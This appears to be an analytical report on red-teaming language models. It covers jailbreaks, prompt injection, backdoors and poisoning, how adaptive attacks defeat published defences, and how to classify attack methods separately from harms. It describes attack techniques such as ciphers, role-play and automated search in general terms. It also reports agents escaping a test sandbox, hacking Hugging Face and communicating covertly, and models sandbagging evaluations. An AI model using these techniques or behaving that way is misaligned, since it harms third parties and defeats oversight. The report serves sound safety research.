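# Adversarial security testing of language models: jailbreak, prompt injection and backdoor tests as evidence of safety

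## What adversarial security testing is and what it can show

Adversarial security testing of a language model means attacking the model, with permission, to learn whether its safeguards against harm still work when someone tries to defeat them. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers attack their own models before release, and outside researchers attack them too. The results go into the safety reports that accompany a launch. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as their main evidence.

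A model that behaves well with cooperative users can behave much worse with hostile ones, so ordinary testing would miss a good deal. MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks for AI, measured this gap in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. When testers added attacks, the average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points for text models and by 25.27 for models that also read images. Results varied widely, and a tactic that worked on one system often did little to another.

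### How a model learns to refuse, and what surrounds it

A developer builds a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, and it absorbs unwanted content along with the rest. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual next stages. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model further on those answers. Then people compare answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward in a last round of training. If the sample answers include refusals of dangerous requests, and the raters prefer refusals for such requests, the model learns to refuse them.

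This procedure trains the model to withhold some of what it learned in pre-training, but does not reliably remove it. Attackers try to get the model to stop withholding it.

Developers therefore add further safeguards. A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from causing harm, including refusal training. Classifiers are programs, often language models themselves, that read the user's request or the draft answer and block it if it looks harmful. Access limits include identity checks and caps on the number of queries. Monitoring means the provider logs what users do and can ban those who keep attacking. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this combination defence-in-depth, in which an attack that gets past one layer should meet another. Vassilev and colleagues caution that a classifier can have the same weaknesses as the model it guards, and that attackers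 can target it too. The number of layers is therefore a poor measure of how well they work together.

### Three families of attack

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists three major threats to language models: jailbreaks, prompt injection, and poisoning together with backdoors. *Safety at Scale* (2025), a survey of 574 papers, lists ten types of attack, some of which aim to copy a model, extract its training data or increase its energy use. The three families in this report concern what an attacker can make a model do.

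A *jailbreak* is an input with which a user, acting as the attacker, gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. MLCommons (2026) points out that a single-message jailbreak requires only the public prompt interface, not access to the model's internals or training data, so anyone with an account can try one.

In *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in content that a model reads, such as a web page, email or document that the user asks it to handle, so that the model acts against its user or its operator (the business that runs the application). The user plays no part in the attack. Models are vulnerable because of how they take in text. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Models to Services* that the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes),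 and that nothing in current models enforces which of them takes priority. The name comes from SQL injection, an older database flaw in which a program pastes a stranger's input into a trusted command.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that someone puts into a model during training and that appears only when a *trigger* is present, such as a word, a phrase or some other condition. The usual method is *data poisoning*, corrupting training data to change what the model learns. According to *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), attackers typically add a small number of manipulated samples or alter the model's parameters directly. A company can also unknowingly import a backdoor by building on a model that someone else trained. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived later rounds of training, including safety training.

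| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | The user | A third party who controls something the model reads | Someone who can alter the training data or the model itself |
| Where does the attack enter? | In the user's own messages | In a web page, email, document or tool result, while the model is in use | In training, before release; the trigger arrives later, in use |
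| Who bears the harm? | Usually people outside the conversation | Usually the user or the operator | Whoever relies on the model, or outsiders if the trigger switches refusals off |
| What property does the test check? | Safeguards hold although the user is trying to get round them | The model keeps to its user's and operator's instructions while reading hostile content | No trigger switches on behaviour that the developer did not intend |
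| Harmless example | A quiz app has orders never to give away an answer, and a player talks it into doing so | A recipe page carries a hidden line telling AI assistants to praise pineapple, and the user's summary praises pineapple | A model answers normally until a question contains the word "teapot", and then it answers in rhyme |

People use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it for jailbreaking. By his definition, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text. Vassilev and colleagues, however, call some attacks by the user "direct prompt injection", so a reader who sees a figure for "prompt injection" should check who the attacker was.

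The families of attack also overlap. A planted trigger can act as a jailbreak that unlocks every forbidden topic at once, and an injected web page can use jailbreak techniques. It is still useful to test them separately because they involve different assumptions about who is malicious. Jailbreak researchers, as Zhou and colleagues note, assume a malicious user and an honest provider, while prompt injection researchers assume a malicious third party and a benign user. A model could consistently refuse harmful requests from its users and still follow malicious instructions in any web page it opens.

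### Where the practice comes from

*Red teaming* means authorised attacks on a system, by people or programs, to find its weaknesses. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union.

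The idea entered computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified systems. By the 1990s organisations were hiring "tiger teams" for similar work. The core of this work is penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system and report its vulnerabilities to the owner, who fixes them. Later exercises also tested whether door locks held, whether employees fell for fraudulent emails, and whether defenders noticed the attack.

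Image recognition models have a different kind of weakness. They can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, so that a model misreads them. Vassilev and colleagues describe stop signs that a vision system took for speed limit signs, and people in glasses whom a high-security system misidentified. Programmers could not fix these errors by correcting a line of code, because the fault lay in what the model had learned from its data. Much of the present toolkit for attacking language models comes from this work. As with image models, attackers use programs that adjust an input step by step until the attack succeeds, and an attack developed on a model with public weights (the numbers set by training) may also work on a closed one. Many defences in this literature looked very strong when published but soon failed against attacks that the defenders had not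 foreseen.

Majumdar and colleagues write that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they came from the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. *Safety at Scale* records a surge in research papers from 2023 on, and 60 per cent of the work it covers is about attacks. Programs now do much of the attacking. In a common arrangement, one model writes the attacks, a second is the target, and a third, the *judge*, decides whether a response counts as a success.

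Majumdar and colleagues think that red teaming lost something when it moved from the military to AI. A military red team questioned a plan before anyone had committed to it, whereas an AI red team mostly attacks a finished model, often without the product, staff and procedures around it. That seems a fair description of most tests in this field, and it limits what they can show about a deployed service.

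### Testing and assurance

A tester looks for failures and reports those found. Assurance is justified confidence that the remaining failures are rare enough, or mild enough, to tolerate in a stated use. Testing can be good without providing assurance. For example, a list of two hundred repaired weaknesses can be the result of good testing, but it doesn't show whether ten or ten thousand remain.

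In avionics and cryptography, engineers can sometimes use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. Vassilev and colleagues would welcome such proofs for neural networks, but the methods are expensive and do not yet scale to large models. Developers therefore have to base their confidence on test results and reasoning. The result is called a safety case, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as a structured argument that a system poses an acceptably low level of risk.

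Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research lab, gives three conditions a test must meet to support such an argument. It must include enough trials to tell a real difference from noise. Its inputs must resemble those the system will receive in use. Success must also generalise beyond the particular prompts, because a model can learn to pass a known test without becoming any safer.

The second condition is a particular problem for security work, since a determined attacker will look for inputs that the testers left out. Evidence on defences is also thin for live commercial services, where it matters most. Zhou and colleagues coded 120 studies of models offered as online services and found that researchers had tried defences on live commercial services at less than half the rate of attacks.

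*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a study of the DEF CON exercise which concluded that red teaming cannot effectively assess the harms that arise once people use AI in society. The same paper reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has described red teaming as a qualitative approach that can precede automated, quantitative evaluation. Red teaming can still be useful, but both points are reasons not to rely on it alone to measure safety.

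### What a successful attack proves, and what a failed search proves

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists if the tester shows that the harmful output is real, that the judge scored it correctly, and that the attack works again on the system as deployed. Failed attempts by other people, however many, don't refute that finding, but it doesn't show how common the weakness is or how much damage it could do.

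A failed search shows only that these attacks, with this much effort, did not succeed against this version of the system. For example, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models, using a toolkit it built to recombine known jailbreak techniques (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It estimated what an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a *universal jailbreak*, defined as one reusable technique that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The estimated cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 across all domains, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

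FAR.AI says the better result is "not a certificate of safety". The researchers tried a representative set of attacks, not every possible one, and a technique that worked on half the requests would not have counted as universal. The headline prices are for a low-effort attacker, and on some models real expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. Within these limits, the result is still useful, because the difference between $58 and more than $14,000 is large and all four models faced the same attacks under the same conditions.

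Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, money or luck would find. They also warn that an assessment applies only to the time of testing, because new attacks appear and developers change their models. The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the testers used a static attack, fixed in advance, or an adaptive one, which they adjusted to the defence.

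Attacks sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran 20 attacks on 11 models and found that a low *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that succeed, can reflect a model's inability to carry out the disguised request. For example, if the attacker writes in a cipher that the model cannot read, the model passes the test, but a more capable successor might be able to read it.

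This asymmetry applies to whether a weakness exists at all. When the question is how often a model fails, a clean result can be strong evidence, as Kaur shows with simple arithmetic. Suppose a bad model fails on one prompt in a hundred and a better one fails half as often. If a model gets through 520 independent prompts without a failure, the odds that it is the better one rise by a factor of about 14. Even a result with one failure would favor the better model, because the bad model would be expected to fail about five times. If both failure rates were ten times lower, a clean result would raise the odds by a factor of only about 1.3. A test of ordinary size therefore gives some evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones, which are the main worry in the most dangerous domains. The arithmetic also assumes that prompts are drawn at random, whereas an attacker searches for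 one that works.

### Harm without an attacker

All these tests involve an adversary, who may be a user, a stranger who controls a web page, or someone upstream in the training process. A model may resist every attack and still do harm of its own accord, for example by giving confident wrong advice or pursuing a task by means that nobody wanted. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude failures outside adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy, from their taxonomy. FAR.AI mentions a more alarming case, in which a developer disclosed that an experimental model had chained several exploits together to escape its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it was running. A model can do that without being jailbroken, so a perfect score on jailbreak tests would not have predicted it.

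Testers also cannot always take a model's behaviour under test at face value. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. If a model settles on one policy as soon as it infers that it is being tested, every test result depends on that policy, and a hundred more tests of the same kind may add very little evidence.

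## Classifying the work: attack methods and cyber misuse are different things

Suppose a tester gets round a chatbot's safeguards and has it write a working computer virus. The label "jailbreak" correctly describes what she did to the model, and "cyber" correctly describes the harm that could follow. Whoever files the finding may well pick only one label, and then people who work on the other topic may never see it.

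*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) separates hazards from attacks. A *hazard* is a category of harm, such as violent crime or self-harm. An *attack* is the mechanism someone uses to bring the harm about, such as role-play or an encoded request. The paper describes the two as "complementary and orthogonal", because testers can use the same attack for every hazard and try many attacks on any one hazard.

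Their benchmark depends on separating the attack method from the hazard. They picked 24 harmful requests for each of eleven hazards, 264 in all. They sent each request to the model in plain form, then again after rewriting it with jailbreak techniques. Since only the form of the request changes, they can attribute a rise in harmful answers to the attack.

"Orthogonal" here means that the labels are separate, not that they are statistically independent. Maple and colleagues note that an attack's effectiveness varies with the hazard. A technique that gets a model to write defamatory text may fail when the request concerns weapons, so a result for one combination of attack and hazard does not carry over to another.

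The word "jailbreak" in a benchmark's name is also little guide to which harms it covers. The eleven hazards do not include cyberattack by name. FAR.AI's leaderboard, by contrast, covers offensive cyber and weapons such as chemical and biological ones, but leaves out hate and self-harm. Both projects publish jailbreak results, but the harms they cover overlap mainly on weapons.

### How other schemes divide the field

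*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at MIT, sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Subdomain 2.2 covers attacks on AI systems themselves, which exploit weaknesses in a system to steal data or make it behave unsafely, for example. Subdomain 4.2 covers people who use AI as a tool to develop cyber weapons or other weapons, or to cause mass harm.

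A jailbreak for malware belongs in both categories, which the scheme allows because Slattery and colleagues do not treat their domains as mutually exclusive. However, most of the other entries name harms to people, such as fraud or unfair discrimination, whereas 2.2 mostly names a way to attack a system. The repository also classifies risks by cause. This second classification records whether a human or an AI system brought about the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after release, but it has no field for the method of attack.

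The big developers classify risks by the harm involved. Their published frontier AI frameworks set out how they will handle the most severe risks from their most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the frameworks of the forum's members, who at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It finds a consensus forming around three domains, which do not include jailbreaking: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour.

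A developer first asks whether a model is capable enough to enable extreme harm if released without extra safeguards. If it is, the developer adds safeguards and asks whether the model is now safe enough to deploy. A jailbreak test, which measures resistance to attack, is evidence only on the second question. On this view, the danger of a jailbreak depends on what the model can do once someone has got past its refusals.

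The cyber domain in these frameworks is wider than cyber misuse. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers typically watch for models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and for models that can carry out a whole attack with no human involved. Amazon's threshold describes the help a moderately skilled person would get in finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities. One of Meta's thresholds describes an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network and mentions no person. Some frameworks also distinguish deliberate misuse from hazards that arise unintentionally from a model's cyber abilities.

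The taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST takes the opposite approach and leaves out the kind of misuse. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative AI largely by the attacker's objective, which may be to make the system unavailable, corrupt its output, obtain private information, or enable misuse by getting round the owner's restrictions. They argue that they can classify this last group without specifying the misuse, because the techniques are often the same whatever the attacker's final aim. They list some attacks more than once, since one technique can serve several objectives, and prompt injection, in their broad sense of the term, appears under all four. The taxonomy is useful for repairing a model, but someone who needs to know whether a weakness lets attackers get help with nerve agents or malware will need another list as well.

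Some surveys put methods and harms on a single list. In *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, Li and Fung sort threats into attacks through the prompt, attacks during training, misuse by malicious people, and risks from autonomous agents. They criticise earlier work for listing "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" side by side, arguing that prompt injection is a technique and jailbreak an objective. That criticism is fair if "prompt injection" means any attack through the prompt, as it does for Li and Fung, but less fair if it means only attacks by a third party. Their own categories also mix methods with harms. A jailbreak for malware is both an attack through the prompt and misuse by a malicious person, so it fits two of the four.

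The AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes another case, a 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues that classifies jailbreaking under "malicious use", next to toxicity. Much jailbreaking is not malicious, because paid testers do it with the developer's permission.

### Two questions to answer before testing

A workable rule is to ask two questions of every study or finding, and to record both answers:

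1. By what method did someone test the system?
2. What harm is at stake?

The attack method in a study may be a jailbreak, prompt injection or a search for a backdoor. Many studies with "cyber" in the title involve no attack on the system. The harm studied may be, for example, biological weapons, cyber misuse, theft of private data or fraud.

It helps to settle the attack method and the type of harm before testing begins, because each determines a different part of the plan. The method determines the threat model, which describes who the imagined attacker is and what access they have, such as an ordinary account for a jailbreak or perhaps the training data for a backdoor. The harm determines which requests or tasks to use and who is competent to judge the results, since a chemist can't tell whether a piece of malware would run. Recording both decisions early also makes it harder to classify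 an awkward result later under whichever heading makes it look least important.

Here is the rule applied to six cases.

| Finding | By what method? | What harm is at stake? |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets past a model's refusals and obtains information about weapons | Jailbreak | Weapons that could kill many people |
| A user gets past a model's refusals and obtains malware | Jailbreak | Cyber misuse |
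| A model with its safeguards removed solves a set of hacking exercises | No attack on the model (capability evaluation) | Cyber misuse |
| An email with hidden instructions makes an assistant leak its user's files | Prompt injection | Theft of private data |
| A coding model writes insecure code when a trigger appears | Backdoor | Vulnerable software, which someone may later exploit |
| OpenAI's agents, during a test, break into the company Hugging Face | No attack on the model (capability evaluation) | Intrusion into another company's computers, with no human misuser |

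The two jailbreaks might use the same technique, and one repair might stop both, but they call for different tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* separates domain-agnostic tests of safeguards, which look for general weaknesses such as a jailbreak that bypasses every safeguard, from domain-specific tests, which check whether the safeguards for one subject prevent a particular form of misuse. A team that ran only domain-agnostic tests could correctly report a jailbreak without knowing how much it would help a would-be hacker.

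In the hacking exercises, the model attacks practice targets. The exercises are easy to misclassify because they involve so many attacks, but nobody attacks the model. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a maximal capability evaluation. Developers usually run it after training the model to follow instructions and before adding guardrails, to find the upper limit of what the model could do and decide which safeguards it needs. The scores are therefore not evidence of whether safeguards work. If the testers turned the safeguards on and tried to jailbreak the model into doing the same exercises, the study would become a jailbreak test with cyber misuse as the harm.

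The leaked files are harder to classify, because the victim would say he had been hacked, yet the model needed no hacking skill. It only had to be able to read email, open files and send messages. A model far below every cyber threshold can still leak a folder, so a developer who looked only at those thresholds would miss this kind of attack. Vassilev and colleagues put such attacks under privacy, which seems right. If the hidden instructions had told the assistant to break into another company's server, the method would still be prompt injection, but the harm would be cyber misuse.

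Vassilev and colleagues also mention coding models that suggest insecure code because their training data was poisoned. The programmer using such a model has asked for nothing harmful, so whether the harm counts as "cyber misuse" depends on the purpose of whoever planted the backdoor. If that person means to exploit the resulting software, they are using the model to prepare an attack. If their purpose is unknown, "vulnerable software" is the safer label. A model can also write insecure code because it codes poorly, and the resulting program may look the same. That case calls for an ordinary quality test, since a search for triggers would find nothing.

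### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Even OpenAI, the company responsible, took some weeks to classify the case in the last row of the table. In July 2026 it was testing several models on ExploitGym, a public benchmark that measures whether AI can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work so that the test would show what they could do. In a description quoted in ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*, the company said that the test environment was isolated and that its only network access was through an internal service for installing software packages.

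The models found a zero-day in that service, a flaw its defenders did not yet know about. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*, they then gave themselves more privileges and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. In OpenAI's first account, the models inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to the benchmark, and went looking for them. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR (2026), a research organisation that investigated the agents' behaviour, found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart,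 had communicated on an unauthorised message board.

On 21 July OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident "an unprecedented cyber incident". By 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it was describing the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". (A model is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend.) OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the event mainly as a security issue, because it involved the compromise of a platform, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI now describes cybersecurity incidents as one way misalignment can show itself, which amounts to using one label for the cause and another for the outcome.

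The method was a capability evaluation. Nobody jailbroke the models, and no reporting on the incident describes injected instructions or a backdoor. The harm was a real cyberattack on a company, but it was not "cyber misuse", because no person used a model to attack. TechTarget reports that the attack had no human operator and was wholly unintended, and quotes Hugging Face's chief executive saying he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

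The MIT repository only partly covers this case. Subdomain 4.2 fits badly because it belongs to the domain of malicious actors. Subdomain 7.1, on AI that acts against its designers' goals, fits well, as does 7.2, on dangerous capabilities, which explicitly covers harm from misaligned systems as well as malicious people. Subdomain 7.6, on risks from many agents interacting, arguably fits too. In the classification by cause, the responsible entity is "AI", but the intent is harder to code. Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The agents were pursuing a goal when they broke in, but OpenAI did not expect them to do so, so a coder could defend either answer. The repository codes risks as "other" when their intent is not clearly specified. It coded 35 per cent of risks as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional, which leaves about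 30 per cent for "other".

The two-question rule works for this incident if whoever applies it doesn't treat every cyber harm as misuse. A note on who, if anyone, intended the harm also helps, because the repairs needed depend on it. Avcioglu reports that OpenAI promised stricter network restrictions, better isolated test environments, tighter access controls and more monitoring. These are sensible responses to a break-out, but they don't explain why the models broke out. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports the company's finding that the failure was as much one of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. An investigator with only the label "cyber incident" would have had little reason to look back that far.

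### Objections to using two labels

Giving a study two labels counts it twice only if someone adds the totals for both labels. Suppose a library has 60 studies of jailbreaks and 30 of cyber misuse, and 20 of these are about both. It has 70 studies in all, not 90. If each study could have only one label, those 20 would have to go under one topic or the other. Putting them under cyber misuse would leave only 40 studies listed under jailbreaks, and putting them under jailbreaks would leave only 10 under cyber misuse. Either way, one total would be too low, and readers would have no way to correct it.

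Both labels can be precise even when they are used together. Maple and colleagues assign each attack to exactly one category, based on its dominant mechanism, and can still report the same responses by attack and by hazard.

A more serious worry is that no team will handle hybrid cases. Suppose a company has one team for attacks on its models and another for cyber misuse. Both might overlook an email with injected instructions that make a model leak files, because the first team thinks about users who want forbidden answers and the second about people who write malware. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) finds a similar gap in existing threat catalogues, including the widely used MITRE ATLAS and OWASP Top 10. It says they have limited coverage of how harmful content and attacks on AI can lead to each other.

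A single label makes this worse, because the case then appears on only one team's list. With two labels it appears on both, and a company can make one person responsible for repairing the weakness and another for judging how much harm it could do, and keep the case open until both have finished. This only partly solves the problem, since labels don't make anyone do the work. People also have to apply them consistently, and Slattery and colleagues admit that they have not yet tested whether independent users can sort new risks reliably with their scheme. There is no reason to think a two-question rule would avoid this problem.

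People use the word "security" for both attacks on models and the misuse of models. In the MIT repository, the "privacy and security" domain includes attacks on AI systems. Li and Fung use "LLM security" to cover those attacks, phishing emails written with a model, and agents that deceive their developers. When OpenAI first thought of the Hugging Face intrusion as a security issue, it meant the compromise of a platform. Slattery and colleagues use a term from psychology, "jingle jangle fallacies", for giving different things the same name or the same thing different names. To avoid this confusion, it is enough to write "attack on a model" or "attack with a model" instead of "AI security" wherever the difference matters. The July intrusion was an attack by a model, which few existing classification schemes accommodate well.

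A scheme with one label per case also hides how method and harm combine. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, automatically assigns its incidents to the MIT domains, and lists 283 under malicious actors and misuse and 76 under privacy and security. These counts don't show how many of the 283 involved getting past a safeguard and how many involved a model that simply did what the user asked, which a developer would want to know when deciding whether to spend money on stronger refusals.

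Labeling each test with both its attack method and the harm it targets makes it possible to draw a grid of methods against harms and find the untested combinations. For example, a developer might have tested jailbreaks against every harm on its list but prompt injection only against data theft. A single list would mark both "prompt injection" and "cyber misuse" as tested, although nobody had checked whether a hostile web page could get the company's agent to attack someone else's server.

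## Testing whether a model resists jailbreaks

A jailbreak test has seven steps. The testers decide who the attacker is, write down what the attacker wants, check how the model handles plain requests, choose the attacks, set a budget, judge the responses, and test again after the developer has fixed the weaknesses found. A choice at any step can greatly change the result, so a figure such as "2 per cent of attacks succeeded" means little on its own. The main example here is the study behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, which Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Security Leaderboard*.

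### The attacker and the attacker's goals

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish attackers who have the whole model and can inspect its internal calculations, attackers who see its text and the probabilities behind it, and attackers who see only the text. Timm and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only the text, as any paying customer does. Such a customer can still do more than someone typing into a chat window. They can use the API, the interface that lets programs send requests to a model, to write the system prompt (standing instructions that the model gives more weight than a user's message) and make up earlier turns of the conversation.

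Besides access, the threat model should state what the attacker needs, because that determines what counts as a failure. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Anthropic, focus mainly on a non-expert who wants to make a weapon. This person can't check the model's claims, so the answers must be reliable. The work has many steps, so the model must help with nearly all of them in detail, and one lucky answer is of little use. Sharma and colleagues therefore test for universal jailbreaks, as do Timm and colleagues. A developer worried about defamation would need a different test, since a single defamatory paragraph can do all the harm.

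Timm and colleagues used 360 goals, or harmful requests, divided evenly among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half state a harmful purpose openly, and the other half are technical requests that would be dangerous to answer whatever the purpose. The technical half excludes requests that become ordinary once the harmful purpose is removed. The study's example is a person asking how to get a gun to shoot a crowd, which becomes an ordinary question about getting a gun if the crowd is left out.

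A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, drafted most of the requests. Two specialists then rated each technical request on whether it made scientific sense, how harmful it was, and whether someone could reword it innocently. They agreed less on chemistry and explosives, where the same procedure often has industrial or educational uses. This vetting matters because a list padded with harmless requests would make every model look weak.

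### Plain requests first

Before attacking, testers send every request in plain words. If the model answers, a later success with a jailbreak is not evidence that the jailbreak worked. Timm and colleagues sent each of 360 requests ten times and counted it as answered if at least one reply was harmful enough. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. When asked, the models also classified almost all of the requests as harmful, so a failure to recognize harm is probably not why any of them later complied under attack.

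A model's refusal of plain requests is little evidence that it resists attack. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), also of FAR.AI, report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Their three attacks succeeded between 98 and 100 per cent of the time in every domain. They estimate the attacker's effort at roughly 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The 15-minute attack had the highest success rate. Someone had posted it on social media for use against the model's predecessor, and it worked without changes.

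Plain requests can also show which safeguard is responding. With Claude Fable 5, something outside the model blocked every plain request before the model wrote anything. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this happened to nearly all the biology requests and none of the cyber requests. A tester who records only "refused" would not capture which safeguard stopped the request.

### What each kind of attack tests

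The usual explanation of why refusal training fails comes from a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues. It attributes successful jailbreaks to competing objectives or mismatched generalisation, according to the summary in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

Objectives compete because developers train a model to be helpful and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a request so that refusing it would mean abandoning something else the model has learned to do, such as staying in character in a story. Generalisation is mismatched when a model's abilities extend beyond its safety training. For example, a model may have learned an obscure cipher from the internet, while its refusal training was mostly in ordinary language. It can then understand a harmful request in the cipher without having learned to refuse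 it. Developers have added many safeguards since 2023, but most of the attacks below still exploit one of these two faults.

**Fixed transformations** change a request by a set rule, such as encoding it or putting it inside a role-play, and do not adapt to the model's responses. They test whether safeguards recognise a familiar request in an unfamiliar form. They take little more work to run than the plain request, but on their own they now rarely succeed against the best-defended models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tried six of them on two Anthropic models, with 46,956 attempts on each. Claude Opus 4.8 gave 80 harmful answers and Claude Fable 5 gave 17.

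**Automated search** uses one model to write an attack, read the target's reply and rewrite the attack. This tests whether a safeguard holds against an attacker who adapts to its weak points. Franco's most effective search pursued several lines of attack at once and dropped the unpromising ones. Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 8.5 per cent of 7,826 requests and Fable 5 to 5.0 per cent, usually within one or two rewrites. Much of the difference arose because Fable 5 more often gave no reply. When they did reply, the two models failed at nearly the same rate.

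Some searches take far more resources than others. Franco abandoned one type of search against a third model, Claude Fable 5.1, because it was too expensive. Nasr and colleagues describe a well-known method that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to find a twenty-token attack text.

**Multi-turn conversation** spreads the attack over several messages and tests whether the safeguards check the whole conversation or only the latest message. Timm and colleagues used six scripted follow-ups, such as a general request for more detail, each of which takes only one more exchange. This is a mild version of the attack because the script stays the same whatever the model replies. An attacker who reads each answer before choosing the next question could probably do better, but the study gives little evidence of how much better.

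Human experts can work out how a defence operates and invent attacks that no automated tool includes. They are also expensive. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes for a prompt injection contest. On a subset of the contest's tasks, automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human contestants together succeeded on every task. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because there were over 500 of them and a task counted as broken if any one of them succeeded.

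### Why fixed attack sets flatter a defence

Many researchers test a new defence against a published list of jailbreaks that worked on an earlier model. The developer can read the list too, and may have blocked the jailbreaks one by one or trained the model on them. A low attack success rate would then show mainly that the developer had already dealt with these attacks. A real attacker would study the defence and look for a way round it.

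Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how much difference this makes by largely repeating the original evaluations of 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. All the attacks used the same kind of loop, which proposed candidates, scored them, kept the best and used those to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote the candidates. In another, the researchers also trained the attacking model on its own results, giving it 32 sessions of five attempts at each target. For each defence, they picked the type of attack they thought most likely to work.

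The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Only two of the 12 were mainly defences against jailbreaks. RPO, which adds optimised text to the prompt, failed against 98 per cent of attacks, and Circuit Breakers, which trains the model on examples of attacks, failed against all of them. The other ten were defences against prompt injection, and the results were similar. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2 per cent under static attacks to 96 per cent under adaptive ones. The most robust defence, a filter called PIGuard, still let through 71 per cent.

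These figures come from tests that assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because the researchers wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computing power that would take. They also tested each defence in isolation, whereas a commercial service may combine several and ban customers who keep attacking. A developer could fairly point out that nobody has broken its particular combination, but this carries weight only if somebody has tried an adaptive attack on the whole combination and failed.

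Static attacks are still useful for comparing models because testers can easily run the same ones against all of them. A model that fails to resist them is certainly weak.

### Setting a budget

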